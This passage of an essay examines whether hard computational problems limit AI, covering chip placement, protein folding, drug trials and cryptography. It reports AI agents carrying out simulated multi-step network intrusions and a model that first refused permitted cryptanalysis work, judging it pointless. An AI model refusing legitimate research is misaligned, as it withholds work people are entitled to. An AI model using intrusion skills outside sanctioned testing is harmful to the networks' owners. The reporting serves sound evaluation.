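Small differences in timing mean little. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Wire length varied by only a few percent, so differences in wire length are much more reliable. The variation in timing also makes it hard to draw conclusions about timing from the five blocks in the *Nature* paper.

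Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. On BlackParrot in an older 45-nanometre process, Google's pre-trained network produced a layout with 31% less wire than a network trained from scratch. On four joined copies of Ariane, the circuit with the most macros, the network trained from scratch failed. The pre-trained network succeeded, but its layout used 14% more wire than the one from annealing and took about 80 times the compute. Pre-training gave no clear gain in speed in their tests on Ariane.

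The public evidence therefore favours the established methods, particularly the commercial placer. The question is still open for Google's private blocks, because AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks and may be better at laying them out. Everyone in the dispute has a stake in the outcome, since Google promotes its AI, Markov's employer sells rival software, and Kahng's group wrote RePlAce. But anyone with the right licences can repeat the San Diego tests, and outside researchers have already reproduced the annealing results.

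### Why more compute did not settle it

AlphaChip minimises a score that only partly reflects what engineers want. Cheng and colleagues compared the scores of 30 low-scoring AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with the wire length and timing of the finished chip designs. The correlations they report imply that, if we pick two of these layouts at random, the one with the lower score has less wire about 70% of the time, but its latest signal is less late only about 53% of the time.

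The human layout of BlackParrot has a cost of 1.186, much worse than AlphaChip's 0.908, yet it has 27% less wire and a quarter of the lateness. An AI with a million times more compute could lower the cost further without producing a better chip. Goldie and colleagues reply that useful training targets are often imperfect, and that language models learn a great deal from predicting the next word. That is fair, but next-word prediction has demonstrably produced useful models, while the only evidence that lowering this cost produces good chips comes from tests that outsiders can't repeat.

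Calculating the true result for every attempt would avoid the mismatch, but it can take days per layout. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposes learning how to score layouts from those made by human experts, who also take account of power supply and electrical effects that simple formulas omit. Other researchers have changed the search method. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists successors to AlphaChip that learn from stored layouts, combine learning with the kind of tree search used in Go, or adjust an existing layout instead of starting from scratch.

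A better method also greatly improved annealing. Cheng and colleagues used an idea from 1994, copying the best runs, and matched or improved on their earlier annealing results with a quarter of the processors. On one design, the value of the cost function fell by 26%.

### AlphaEvolve and design agents

AI can also change the circuit before layout begins. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs by repeated trial, as Nvidia's agents did with SAT solvers. Genewein and colleagues include its improvements to production circuits in their list of recent AI achievements. In the published example, which is modest, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices, saving area and power. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and adopted the change for an upcoming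 chip. But Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, acknowledge that the ordinary design software found the same saving at a later stage.

Chip-design companies now sell AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 Cadence announced the ChipStack AI Super Agent, and Siemens added agents to its verification software, Questa One. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites both, as well as HWE-Bench, which tests whether agents can repair real hardware bugs. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, covers other agents that write circuit descriptions or check them by formal proof.

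Sellers' announcements are poor evidence of better chips, but their emphasis on verification makes sense. A layout with 5% too much wire still works, while a bug that engineers discover after manufacture can cause months of delay and require another expensive production run. Agents that catch such bugs early could save more time than a better placer.

### What shorter wires are worth

Suppose a new placer cuts the total wire length of a chip by 10%. Switching a wire between 0 and 1 takes energy roughly in proportion to its length. In a 2004 study of an Intel processor, Nir Magen and colleagues attributed about half of the switching power to wires. If every wire shrank by 10%, such a chip would save about 5% of its switching power.

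The San Diego results provide a rough check on how much power shorter wiring saves. On MemPool Group in a 12-nanometre process, the commercial layout had 14% less wire than AlphaChip's and used 8% less power. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, it had 30% less wire but used only 3% less power. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, it had 17% less wire and used almost the same power. A 10% cut in wire therefore seems to reduce power by between nothing and about 6%, though the layouts also differed in other ways.

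The effect on speed is even less predictable, because the slowest signal path limits the clock. If wires cause 30% of the delay on that path and become 10% shorter, the chip can run about 3% faster. If only the wires on other paths become shorter, it runs no faster. For the BlackParrot design at 45 nanometres, annealing's layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's, but its signals missed their timing deadlines by twice as much in total.

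A better layout doesn't automatically make a chip cheaper to produce either, since the block usually stays the same size. The saving is mostly in electricity. A chip that draws 500 watts for five years uses about 21,900 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1,750 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Saving 2% is worth $35 per chip, or $35 million for a million chips. That is more than enough to pay for a better placer, but it would give a company little advantage over a competitor.

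A 2% gain equals about three days of growth in effective compute, if that grows tenfold a year as Genewein and colleagues estimate. If we count only their figure for cheaper hardware, 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the gain equals less than three weeks of growth.

In *Large-Scale Circuit Placement* (2005), Cong and several colleagues wrote that closing the gap found on PEKO and similar circuits would be worth several generations of manufacturing technology. I doubt that this applies today. If real layouts still had 50% more wire than necessary, perfect placement would remove a third of the wire and, by the rough conversion above, save between almost nothing and 20% of the power. By comparison, TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, advertised a power saving of 25 to 30% for the single step from its 5-nanometre to its 3-nanometre process.

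### Hard design problems and self-improving AI

In early online debates about self-improving AI, some sceptics argued that NP-hard design problems would slow it down. Circuit design involves variants of the travelling salesman problem and of graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. If such problems are as hard as theorists believe, each round of better hardware might take much more effort than the last. The sceptics admitted that their argument rested on unproven conjectures and called for more research. Opponents replied that hardware had improved quickly for decades despite these obstacles.

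The reply is correct about placement. Engineers don't need the best layout, and in the San Diego tests the commercial program never took more than two hours to find a good one. If P = NP and a computer could find perfect layouts instantly, the chips would probably use a few percent less power. The sceptics may still be right that better layouts alone won't lead to rapid self-improvement, but mainly because there is so little left to gain, rather than because placement is NP-hard.

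Deciding what to build brings larger gains than improving the layout. Google's first TPU ran trained neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its day, according to Norman Jouppi and colleagues (2017), because its designers gave most of the chip to one kind of calculation. Mirhoseini and colleagues argue that fast placement would let designers try many more architectures, since judging each one would no longer take months of human work. On this view, a placer's speed matters more than cutting wire length by another few percent. The established placers are already fast, but fully evaluating a layout still takes much longer than producing it.

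Manufacturing causes delays that no layout program can remove. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020), by Google researchers, notes that chips take years to design, so designers have to guess what future software will need. Engineers finished the AlphaChip layouts for Trillium in October 2022, and cloud customers got general access to the chip in December 2024. If placement took two of those 26 months and an AI did it in a day, the chip would arrive about 8% sooner. An advanced wafer spends around three months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build and costs more than $10 billion.

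An AI company with better chip designs would also have to compete with its rivals for the same few factories. It could use its share of the factories' output more efficiently, and if its AI designed a much better architecture, the company might gain a real lead once the chips arrived. Until then, it would have to rely on better software for the chips it already owns.

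## Protein structure: a hard problem in theory that nature had made easier

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and folds itself into a compact shape that largely determines what it does. In the early 1960s the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence of amino acids is usually enough to determine the shape. Reading a sequence is cheap, but working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so scientists have tried for more than 50 years to calculate the shape from the sequence.

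A protein chain can't find its folded shape by trying every possible one, as the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the late 1960s. Karplus (1997) calculates that a chain of 100 amino acids with 10⁷⁰ possible shapes would need about 10⁵² years to try them all, at 10⁻¹¹ seconds each. Real proteins usually fold in milliseconds to seconds.

### Folding on a grid

To study folding mathematically, theorists use the HP (hydrophobic-polar) model, which Ken Dill developed in the 1980s. It has only two kinds of amino acid: H, which repels water, and P, which attracts it. The chain lies on a grid, with neighbours in the chain on neighbouring points and no two amino acids on the same point. A folding scores one for every pair of H's that are next to each other on the grid but not in the chain. The best folding, which has the highest score, tends to gather the H's in the middle, as real proteins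 do with amino acids that repel water.

OPIG's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* uses the chain HPPH as an example. On a flat grid, ignoring rotations and mirror images, this chain has five possible shapes: a straight line, an L with the bend at either inner bead, a step and a U. Only the U puts the two H's next to each other, so it is the best fold, with a score of one.

Adding two beads to make HPPHPH raises the number of shapes to 36, and exactly one of them scores two. In that shape, the chain goes up, right, down, down and left, which puts the first bead next to both the fourth and the sixth. According to American Scientist's *Prototeins* (1998), each further bead multiplies the number of shapes by about 2.6, so a chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁴⁰.

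### The proofs of 1998

Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best folding on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998) proved the same for a two-dimensional grid in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*. They showed how to translate any network into a chain that reaches a certain score only if the network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. As part of this translation, they give each point a string of bits, chosen so that the number of places where two strings differ shows whether the points are linked.

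Fast methods with guarantees exist, but the guarantees are weak. *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* describes a method by William Hart and Sorin Istrail that achieves about three-eighths of the best score. If the best folding has 80 contacts, the method may find only 30. Even a folding with 75 could have a completely different shape from the best one, so a biologist couldn't necessarily learn what the protein looks like from a folding with a near-optimal score.

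Some writers took protein folding as a warning about AI. Ramez Naam, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, notes that computational chemistry is still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s. He says some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult, and thinks that making a mind more intelligent could well be too.

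### Why real proteins are easier

The 1998 proofs are about the worst case among all possible chains, and living things use very unusual ones. Brian Hayes, writing in American Scientist, checked all 16,384 HP chains of 14 beads on a flat grid and found that only 955 have a single best folding. A cell needs every copy of a protein to take the same shape, so natural selection favours chains with a single best folding.

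Selection also favours chains that fold quickly. Martin Karplus and Eugene Shakhnovich simulated 200 chains on a three-dimensional grid, using a more realistic model of the forces. Thirty of them repeatedly found their best folding within 50 million small random moves, enough to try only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. Their work suggests that a chain finds its best folding more easily when that folding is much more stable than the next best. Other molecules help some real proteins fold, and some proteins never reach their most stable shape.

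Someone could still encode a hard routing problem in an artificial chain of amino acids. But there is no reason to expect that chain to fold into the solution, because evolution never selected it for folding.

Evolution also left evidence that programs can use. Suppose a large amino acid and a small one touch inside a protein. A mutation that enlarges the small one may spoil the fit, unless another mutation shrinks its partner. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers turned to such statistical clues by about 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy. They could also learn from past experiments, which had supplied the public Protein Data Bank with about 175,000 structures by 2021 (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, *Protein structure prediction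 by AlphaFold2*, 2021).

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the Google DeepMind program that combined these sources of information. It works as follows:

1. Search databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein. Line them up in a table, so that each column shows the same position in every relative.
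2. Make another table with an entry for every pair of positions, to record how the two probably lie relative to each other.
3. Pass information between the tables through 48 blocks of a neural network. Columns that vary together suggest contact. The network also compares pairs in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. Treat each amino acid as a separate piece, with all the pieces starting at the same point, and let the network move and turn them into place. The chain may break for a while, which lets every part move at once.
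5. Feed the result back through the network several times. Then estimate how reliable each amino acid's position is.

A final step removes small clashes between atoms, using a physical model of the forces between them. Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the structure more accurate.

Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The network learned from known structures and from an earlier version's confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. The trained network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the database search.

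AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 round of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. Prediction errors are given in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| Median error along the chain's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
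| Median error for all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Summed contest score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports the summed scores, which add up how far a team was above the average on each target. The error figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. With that 5% included, Bouatta and colleagues put the backbone error below 1.6 Å for half of the targets. AlphaFold 2 did poorly on five of about 100 targets.

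CASP also scores predictions from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. For proteins that resembled no known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016, 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. Scores above 95 are within experimental accuracy.

### Simulating every atom

A program can also calculate the forces on every atom, move the atoms a tiny distance, and repeat. This avoids Levinthal's search, because the simulated protein only has to go through the shapes that the real one does. The amount of computation depends on how long the protein takes to fold rather than on how many shapes it could take.

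The amount of computation is still enormous. Each step covers about 2.5 millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes about 400 billion steps. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a supercomputer called Anton for this work. The original machine simulated about 17 microseconds a day for a small protein in water, or a millisecond in two months. By 2011 it had simulated 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids folding into shapes close to the experimental ones. At the original machine's speed, a protein that takes a second to fold would need about 160 years. More processors help only up to a point, since each step depends on the one before. Faster hardware also doesn't correct errors in the formulas for the forces, which are approximate.

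Folding@home has used volunteers' computers for similar simulations since 2000. During the Covid-19 pandemic more than a million people took part, and the project briefly exceeded two billion billion operations a second. Judging by the machines' peak speeds, it could then do about as much arithmetic in an hour as one AlphaFold 2 training run did in 11 days. So simulation did not fail to match AlphaFold 2 for lack of computing power.

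The comparison slightly understates the value of simulation, which also shows how a protein moves. Folding@home's volunteers simulated a total of a tenth of a second of motion in the coronavirus's proteins and found pockets that the static structures did not reveal. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded structure but doesn't explain how the protein folds.

### What remains unsolved in 2026

*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls predicting the overall shape of a single compact protein unit "nearly solved" and reports that predictors missed none of the shapes in the 2024 round. For the next round, the organisers asked laboratories for proteins that AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, struggles to predict. CASP (2026) reports signs of a plateau in the 2024 results and lists several weaknesses.

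Many of the remaining failures are cases where evolution provides little evidence. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, which is often a problem with viral proteins. CASP calls the binding of antibodies to their targets a major failure area. An antibody adapts to its target within weeks inside one person, so the two have no long shared evolutionary history for a program to use. Deep learning is usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and both fail badly when no similar structure is known.

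Protein motion is also difficult to predict. Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 generally gives only the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank.

Knowing the correct shape isn't enough to predict how strongly a drug will bind, either. Michael Gilson and colleagues assessed this task in the 2024 round and found that the best ranking of drug-like molecules by binding strength had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured ranking. It placed the stronger binder higher in about 71% of pairs. Giving the teams the experimental structures did not improve their rankings.

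Predicting the effects of mutations is also hard. A single changed amino acid can disable a protein while barely altering its predicted shape. In 2025, the best general models' rankings of mutations had an average correlation of only about 0.5 with the measurements in ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 laboratory experiments.

The results of the 2026 round appeared at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines on a supercomputer and picks the best of their structures. The report relies on information from the winners' own centre and gives rankings without accuracy scores, so readers can't tell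 from it whether antibody predictions are now good enough to use or how much the extra computing power helped.

There is better evidence that new data helps. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, reports that a group of drug companies retrained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 of their own structures. The retrained model did much better than models trained only on public data, which contains few examples of proteins bound to drug molecules.

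A blind test of antibody design also gave participants plenty of data. Teams from 29 organisations submitted 511 antibodies against a coronavirus protein, and independent laboratories tested them. Aureka (2026), the company that won the main task, says its best design bound about 2,000 times more tightly than the starting antibody. But the coronavirus protein is one of the most thoroughly studied proteins in the world, and the organisers supplied screening results, so the test gives little evidence of what a program could do with an unfamiliar target.

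### A method without guarantees

A sceptic can rightly reply that AlphaFold has not refuted the hardness results, and that P ≠ NP is as plausible as before. AlphaFold is a heuristic that sometimes gets a protein badly wrong, and biologists still need experiments to confirm its predictions.

But the lack of a guarantee matters less than the sceptic suggests. AlphaFold 2 is often accurate to within the width of an atom without one, while Hart and Istrail's guaranteed method is no use for finding the shape of a real protein. AlphaFold 2's reliability estimates correlate fairly well (0.76) with its actual accuracy on newer structures, so a biologist can see which parts to check. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* treats the predictions as hypotheses. When it appeared in 2021, only 35% of human proteins had any experimental structure, often of just a fragment.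 Predictions also speed up experiments by giving crystallographers a starting model for interpreting their X-ray data.

AlphaFold's dependence on past experiments gives the sceptic a stronger argument. Laboratories spent half a century determining the structures it learned from. In 1980, when the Protein Data Bank held fewer than 100 structures, a computer a million times faster would not have been enough to train AlphaFold. Simulation might have worked instead, but only with accurate enough formulas for the forces between atoms.

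### From a structure to a medicine

A predicted structure can help chemists find a molecule that binds to a protein. In 2023 the company Insilico Medicine reported that it had used AlphaFold's predicted structure of CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer, to find such a molecule in 30 days, making only seven candidates. The molecule bound weakly, so it was only a starting point for developing a drug.

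Later stages take most of the time and have most of the failures. The table uses estimates from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

| Step | Typical time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 trials, mainly of safety | 1.5 years | 54% |
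| Phase 2 trials, the first real test of benefit | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase 3 trials, in large groups of patients | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

Even if an AI completed the first step in a day, a typical drug would still take nine years. Researchers have to recruit patients for trials and wait to see what happens to them. Manufacturers have to produce consistent batches and store samples for months or years to find out how long the drug keeps.

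Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, shows how much time AI can save. The company used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, and says it had a candidate within 18 months, three years less than the typical time in the table. In a Phase 2 trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients across four groups.

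Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has got further. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulations of how tightly candidate molecules would bind, a much smaller task than simulating a whole protein as it folds. Other projects failed. In May 2025 Recursion, which uses AI to find treatments, dropped its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer-term results did not confirm early signs of benefit. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug designed by AI.

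*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, counted successes in 21 of 24 completed Phase 1 trials, but in only four in ten Phase 2 trials, which is about the usual rate for that phase. AI therefore seems to produce molecules that are safer or easier for the body to handle, though the companies may have chosen easier targets. There is no sign yet that AI is better at choosing which biological process to interfere with, and choosing the wrong one is a common reason drugs fail in Phase 2.

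By Paul and colleagues' figures, a drug entering Phase 1 has a 12% chance of reaching patients. Raising the Phase 1 success rate to 21 in 24 would increase that chance to 19%. Doubling the Phase 2 rate as well would bring it to 38%, but would probably require knowing much more about what causes each disease.

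## Encryption: hardness made on purpose

A bank needs its cipher to be hard to break, whereas a delivery company would benefit if its routing problem were easy. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and cryptographers try to choose methods that would take an attacker without the key an impractical amount of computation to break. This is the strongest case for sceptics about computing power, because an AI trying to read a message without the key would face a problem that people deliberately made hard.

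### Why NP-hardness is not enough

A cipher needs average-case hardness, which means that a randomly chosen key must almost always produce a hard instance. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this. An NP-hard problem might be easy in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a cipher based on it would then protect only one user in a thousand. The user must also be able to generate the hard instance together with its solution. Cryptographers call a function with these properties one-way, meaning that it is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs.

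In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a cipher based on a version of the knapsack problem, one of Adams's three examples of natural obstacles. Its secret key is a list of weights in which each weight exceeds the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30. Such a list makes the problem trivial, because repeatedly taking the largest weight that fits shows which weights add up to a given total. For a total of 37, the first weight is 30 and the second is 7.

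The owner disguises the list by multiplying each weight by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 61. This gives 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22, which anyone may see. To send the bits 00101, a sender adds the third and fifth of these weights and transmits the sum, 80. To undo the disguise, the owner multiplies 80 by 18 and again keeps the remainder after division by 61, which is 37. An eavesdropper seems to face a general knapsack problem. But in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to defeat the disguise, which made the cipher useless even though the general knapsack problem is still NP-hard.

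Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, any key that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly. A proof that P ≠ NP, however, would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) describes five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo set out in 1995, in order of increasing hardness. In Pessiland, typical instances of some problems are hard, but cryptography fails because nobody can generate hard instances together with their solutions. In Minicrypt, two people who already share a key can communicate secretly, but strangers can't agree on one over an open line.

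Cryptographers have come closest to guaranteeing hardness with lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that for certain lattice problems, solving random instances is as hard as solving the worst instances of a related approximation problem. But nobody has proved that the approximation problem is hard, so its hardness is still an assumption. The problem is probably not NP-hard at the accuracy that ciphers rely on.

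The one-time pad is a cipher whose security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute. It combines a message with a random key of the same length, which makes every possible message equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of computing power helps. But the two sides have to exchange as much secret key as they will ever send in messages, so few people use it.

### Trying every key

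The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects most internet traffic. It is a symmetric cipher, meaning both sides use the same key, and its shortest keys have 128 bits. An attacker with one message and its encrypted form could try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) keys.

Suppose the world's AI chips together equal 50 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, about three times what the research organisation Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. Suppose also that each chip does nothing but test keys, at 100 billion a second, which is probably several times too fast.

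| Compute | Time to try every 128-bit key | Longest key they could search in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 2.2 trillion years | About 87 bits |
| A thousand times more | 2.2 billion years | About 97 bits |
| A million times more | 2.2 million years | About 107 bits |

On average, the search would find the key halfway through. A thousand times as many chips could search keys about ten bits longer in the same time, but they would be hard to power. At 700 watts each, the 50 million chips draw 35 gigawatts, so a thousand times as many would draw 35 terawatts, nearly twice humanity's present energy use from all sources.

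Strengthening encryption takes the defender little extra computation. AES uses 14 rounds of scrambling with a 256-bit key, compared with 10 for a 128-bit key, so encrypting a message takes roughly 40% more work, while the number of possible keys grows by a factor of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

More computing power does break encryption when the key is too short. DES, the previous American standard, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The chips in the table could try every possible DES key in about a hundredth of a second.

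### Factoring and the fall of SIKE

Strangers on the internet need public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. An attacker who could factor that product could compute the secret key.

Trying possible factors of a 250-digit number one by one could take more than 10¹²⁰ divisions. The best classical method, the number field sieve, collects many smaller numbers that are easy to factor and combines them into an equation that reveals the factors of the large one. The largest public results show how far it has got:

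| Year | Size of number | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 768 bits | About 2,000 core-years |
| 2019 | 795 bits | About 900 core-years |
| 2020 | 829 bits | About 2,700 core-years |

The 795-bit number was larger than the 768-bit one but took less than half the processor time to factor. Fabrice Boudot and colleagues, who factored it, credited better variants of the algorithm and better settings as well as newer processors.

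A thousand times the compute used for the 2020 record would be enough to factor numbers of about 1,090 bits, according to the standard formula for the sieve's running time. That is 260 bits more than the record, while the same increase in compute gains only ten bits against AES, which is why RSA needs much longer keys. RSA keys are usually 2,048 bits today, and factoring a number that long would take about 230 billion times the compute of the 2020 record, by the same formula.

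A quantum computer could avoid this work with the algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Existing machines are far too small and unreliable. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15. But the estimated requirements keep falling as people find better ways to run the algorithm. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered this to less than one million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports a further reduction, found with AI assistance, in a paper of 23 November 2026.

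To prepare, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing post-quantum methods, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. One candidate, SIKE, passed several rounds of expert review. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem published in 1997 to recover its keys in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The older attacks would not have broken SIKE even with a million times more compute.

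### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives evidence that an AI can find such pieces. It describes new attacks found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The two main ones cost about $100,000 each to develop.

| Target | Best attack before | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version of a proposed signature scheme | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
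| AES-128, with 7 of its 10 rounds | A method from 2013 | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ steps | Under an hour on a desktop computer |

The serious case was HAWK, a scheme for producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was in the third round of a NIST selection process after two years of expert review. Its security depends on how hard it is to match a disguised lattice to a simple one. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Mythos found one in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist.

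The symmetry roughly halves the exponent in the number of steps an attack takes, which for HAWK-256 means 67 million times fewer steps. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack recovered working keys for two test versions within hours on one server, and that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK another way. The attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would restore the lost security. But they would also make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Fast Feed reports that HAWK's developer withdrew it.

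The AES result matters much less. The attack breaks only a weakened version of the cipher that nobody uses, and the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, then do about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) doubts that the full calculated speed-up would hold in practice, since nobody can run the attack to check. The model found the idea in a week, after at first refusing to try on the grounds that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident in the idea.

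The blog post also explains why symmetric ciphers may resist attack longer than public-key methods. Their designers can make them as messy as they like, which leaves little structure for an attacker to exploit. Public-key methods need a neat mathematical function that is hard to reverse without a secret, and people have found only a handful of those.

These results are the clearest evidence so far of what spending on compute can achieve. At $2 an hour per H100, $100,000 would pay for testing about 2⁶⁴ AES keys, with one chance in 18 billion billion of finding the right one. Spending the same sum on a model that looks for weaknesses led to a candidate's removal from an official selection process. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it reported no attack on any cipher in use.

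### Lattices and the new 3-SAT algorithm

Anthropic's next results came closer to deployed systems. On 30 November 2026 it published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. For very large instances, the algorithm's running time grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes people use, the algorithm is much slower than the known attacks, which are also impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. The algorithm gains its advantage only as lattice blocks get larger, and the standards gain strength by using more blocks rather than larger ones.

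Anthropic itself said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the efficient kind behind both standards, although three companion papers strengthened the case for the unstructured kind. The cryptocurrency executive quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) therefore went too far in dismissing the papers with that phrase. The review group expects improvements to the attack, but nobody knows whether any of them will matter at practical sizes.

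The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier raised similar fears. OpenAI's science lead reportedly confirmed that the company had checked that the result doesn't break existing encryption, according to an explanation by Claude reproduced in Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*. This is third-hand, but the arithmetic supports it. A formula that describes AES needs far fewer than a million variables, while the new 3-SAT algorithm beats older ones only on formulas too large for anyone to write down.

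The refutation has had some effect on cryptography, though. IT-Administrator reports that researchers have since used it to build slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, and these need no quantum computer. "Subexponential" describes how an attack's running time grows with the size of the problem, so it does not by itself show that a deployed key, whose size is fixed, can be broken. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standard that relies on it.

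### Going around the cipher

An attacker who wants a company's files rarely needs to break its encryption. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, of the breaches whose starting point was known, 22% began with stolen or misused login details, 20% with a software flaw and 16% with a deceptive message. "Attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself," an expert told Infosecurity Magazine; they attack its implementation instead.

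*Complexity no Bar to AI* supports this point with the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2013. The agency had intercepted computers in the post, tapped private cables, obtained keys by legal order and collected software flaws that nobody else knew about. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often "among the least of the factors" that determine a system's security.

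AI systems are getting better at this kind of attack, and extra compute does help here. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete intrusion takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 14 hours. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, the oldest model completed 1.7 steps on average and the newest 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

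In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole intrusion, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

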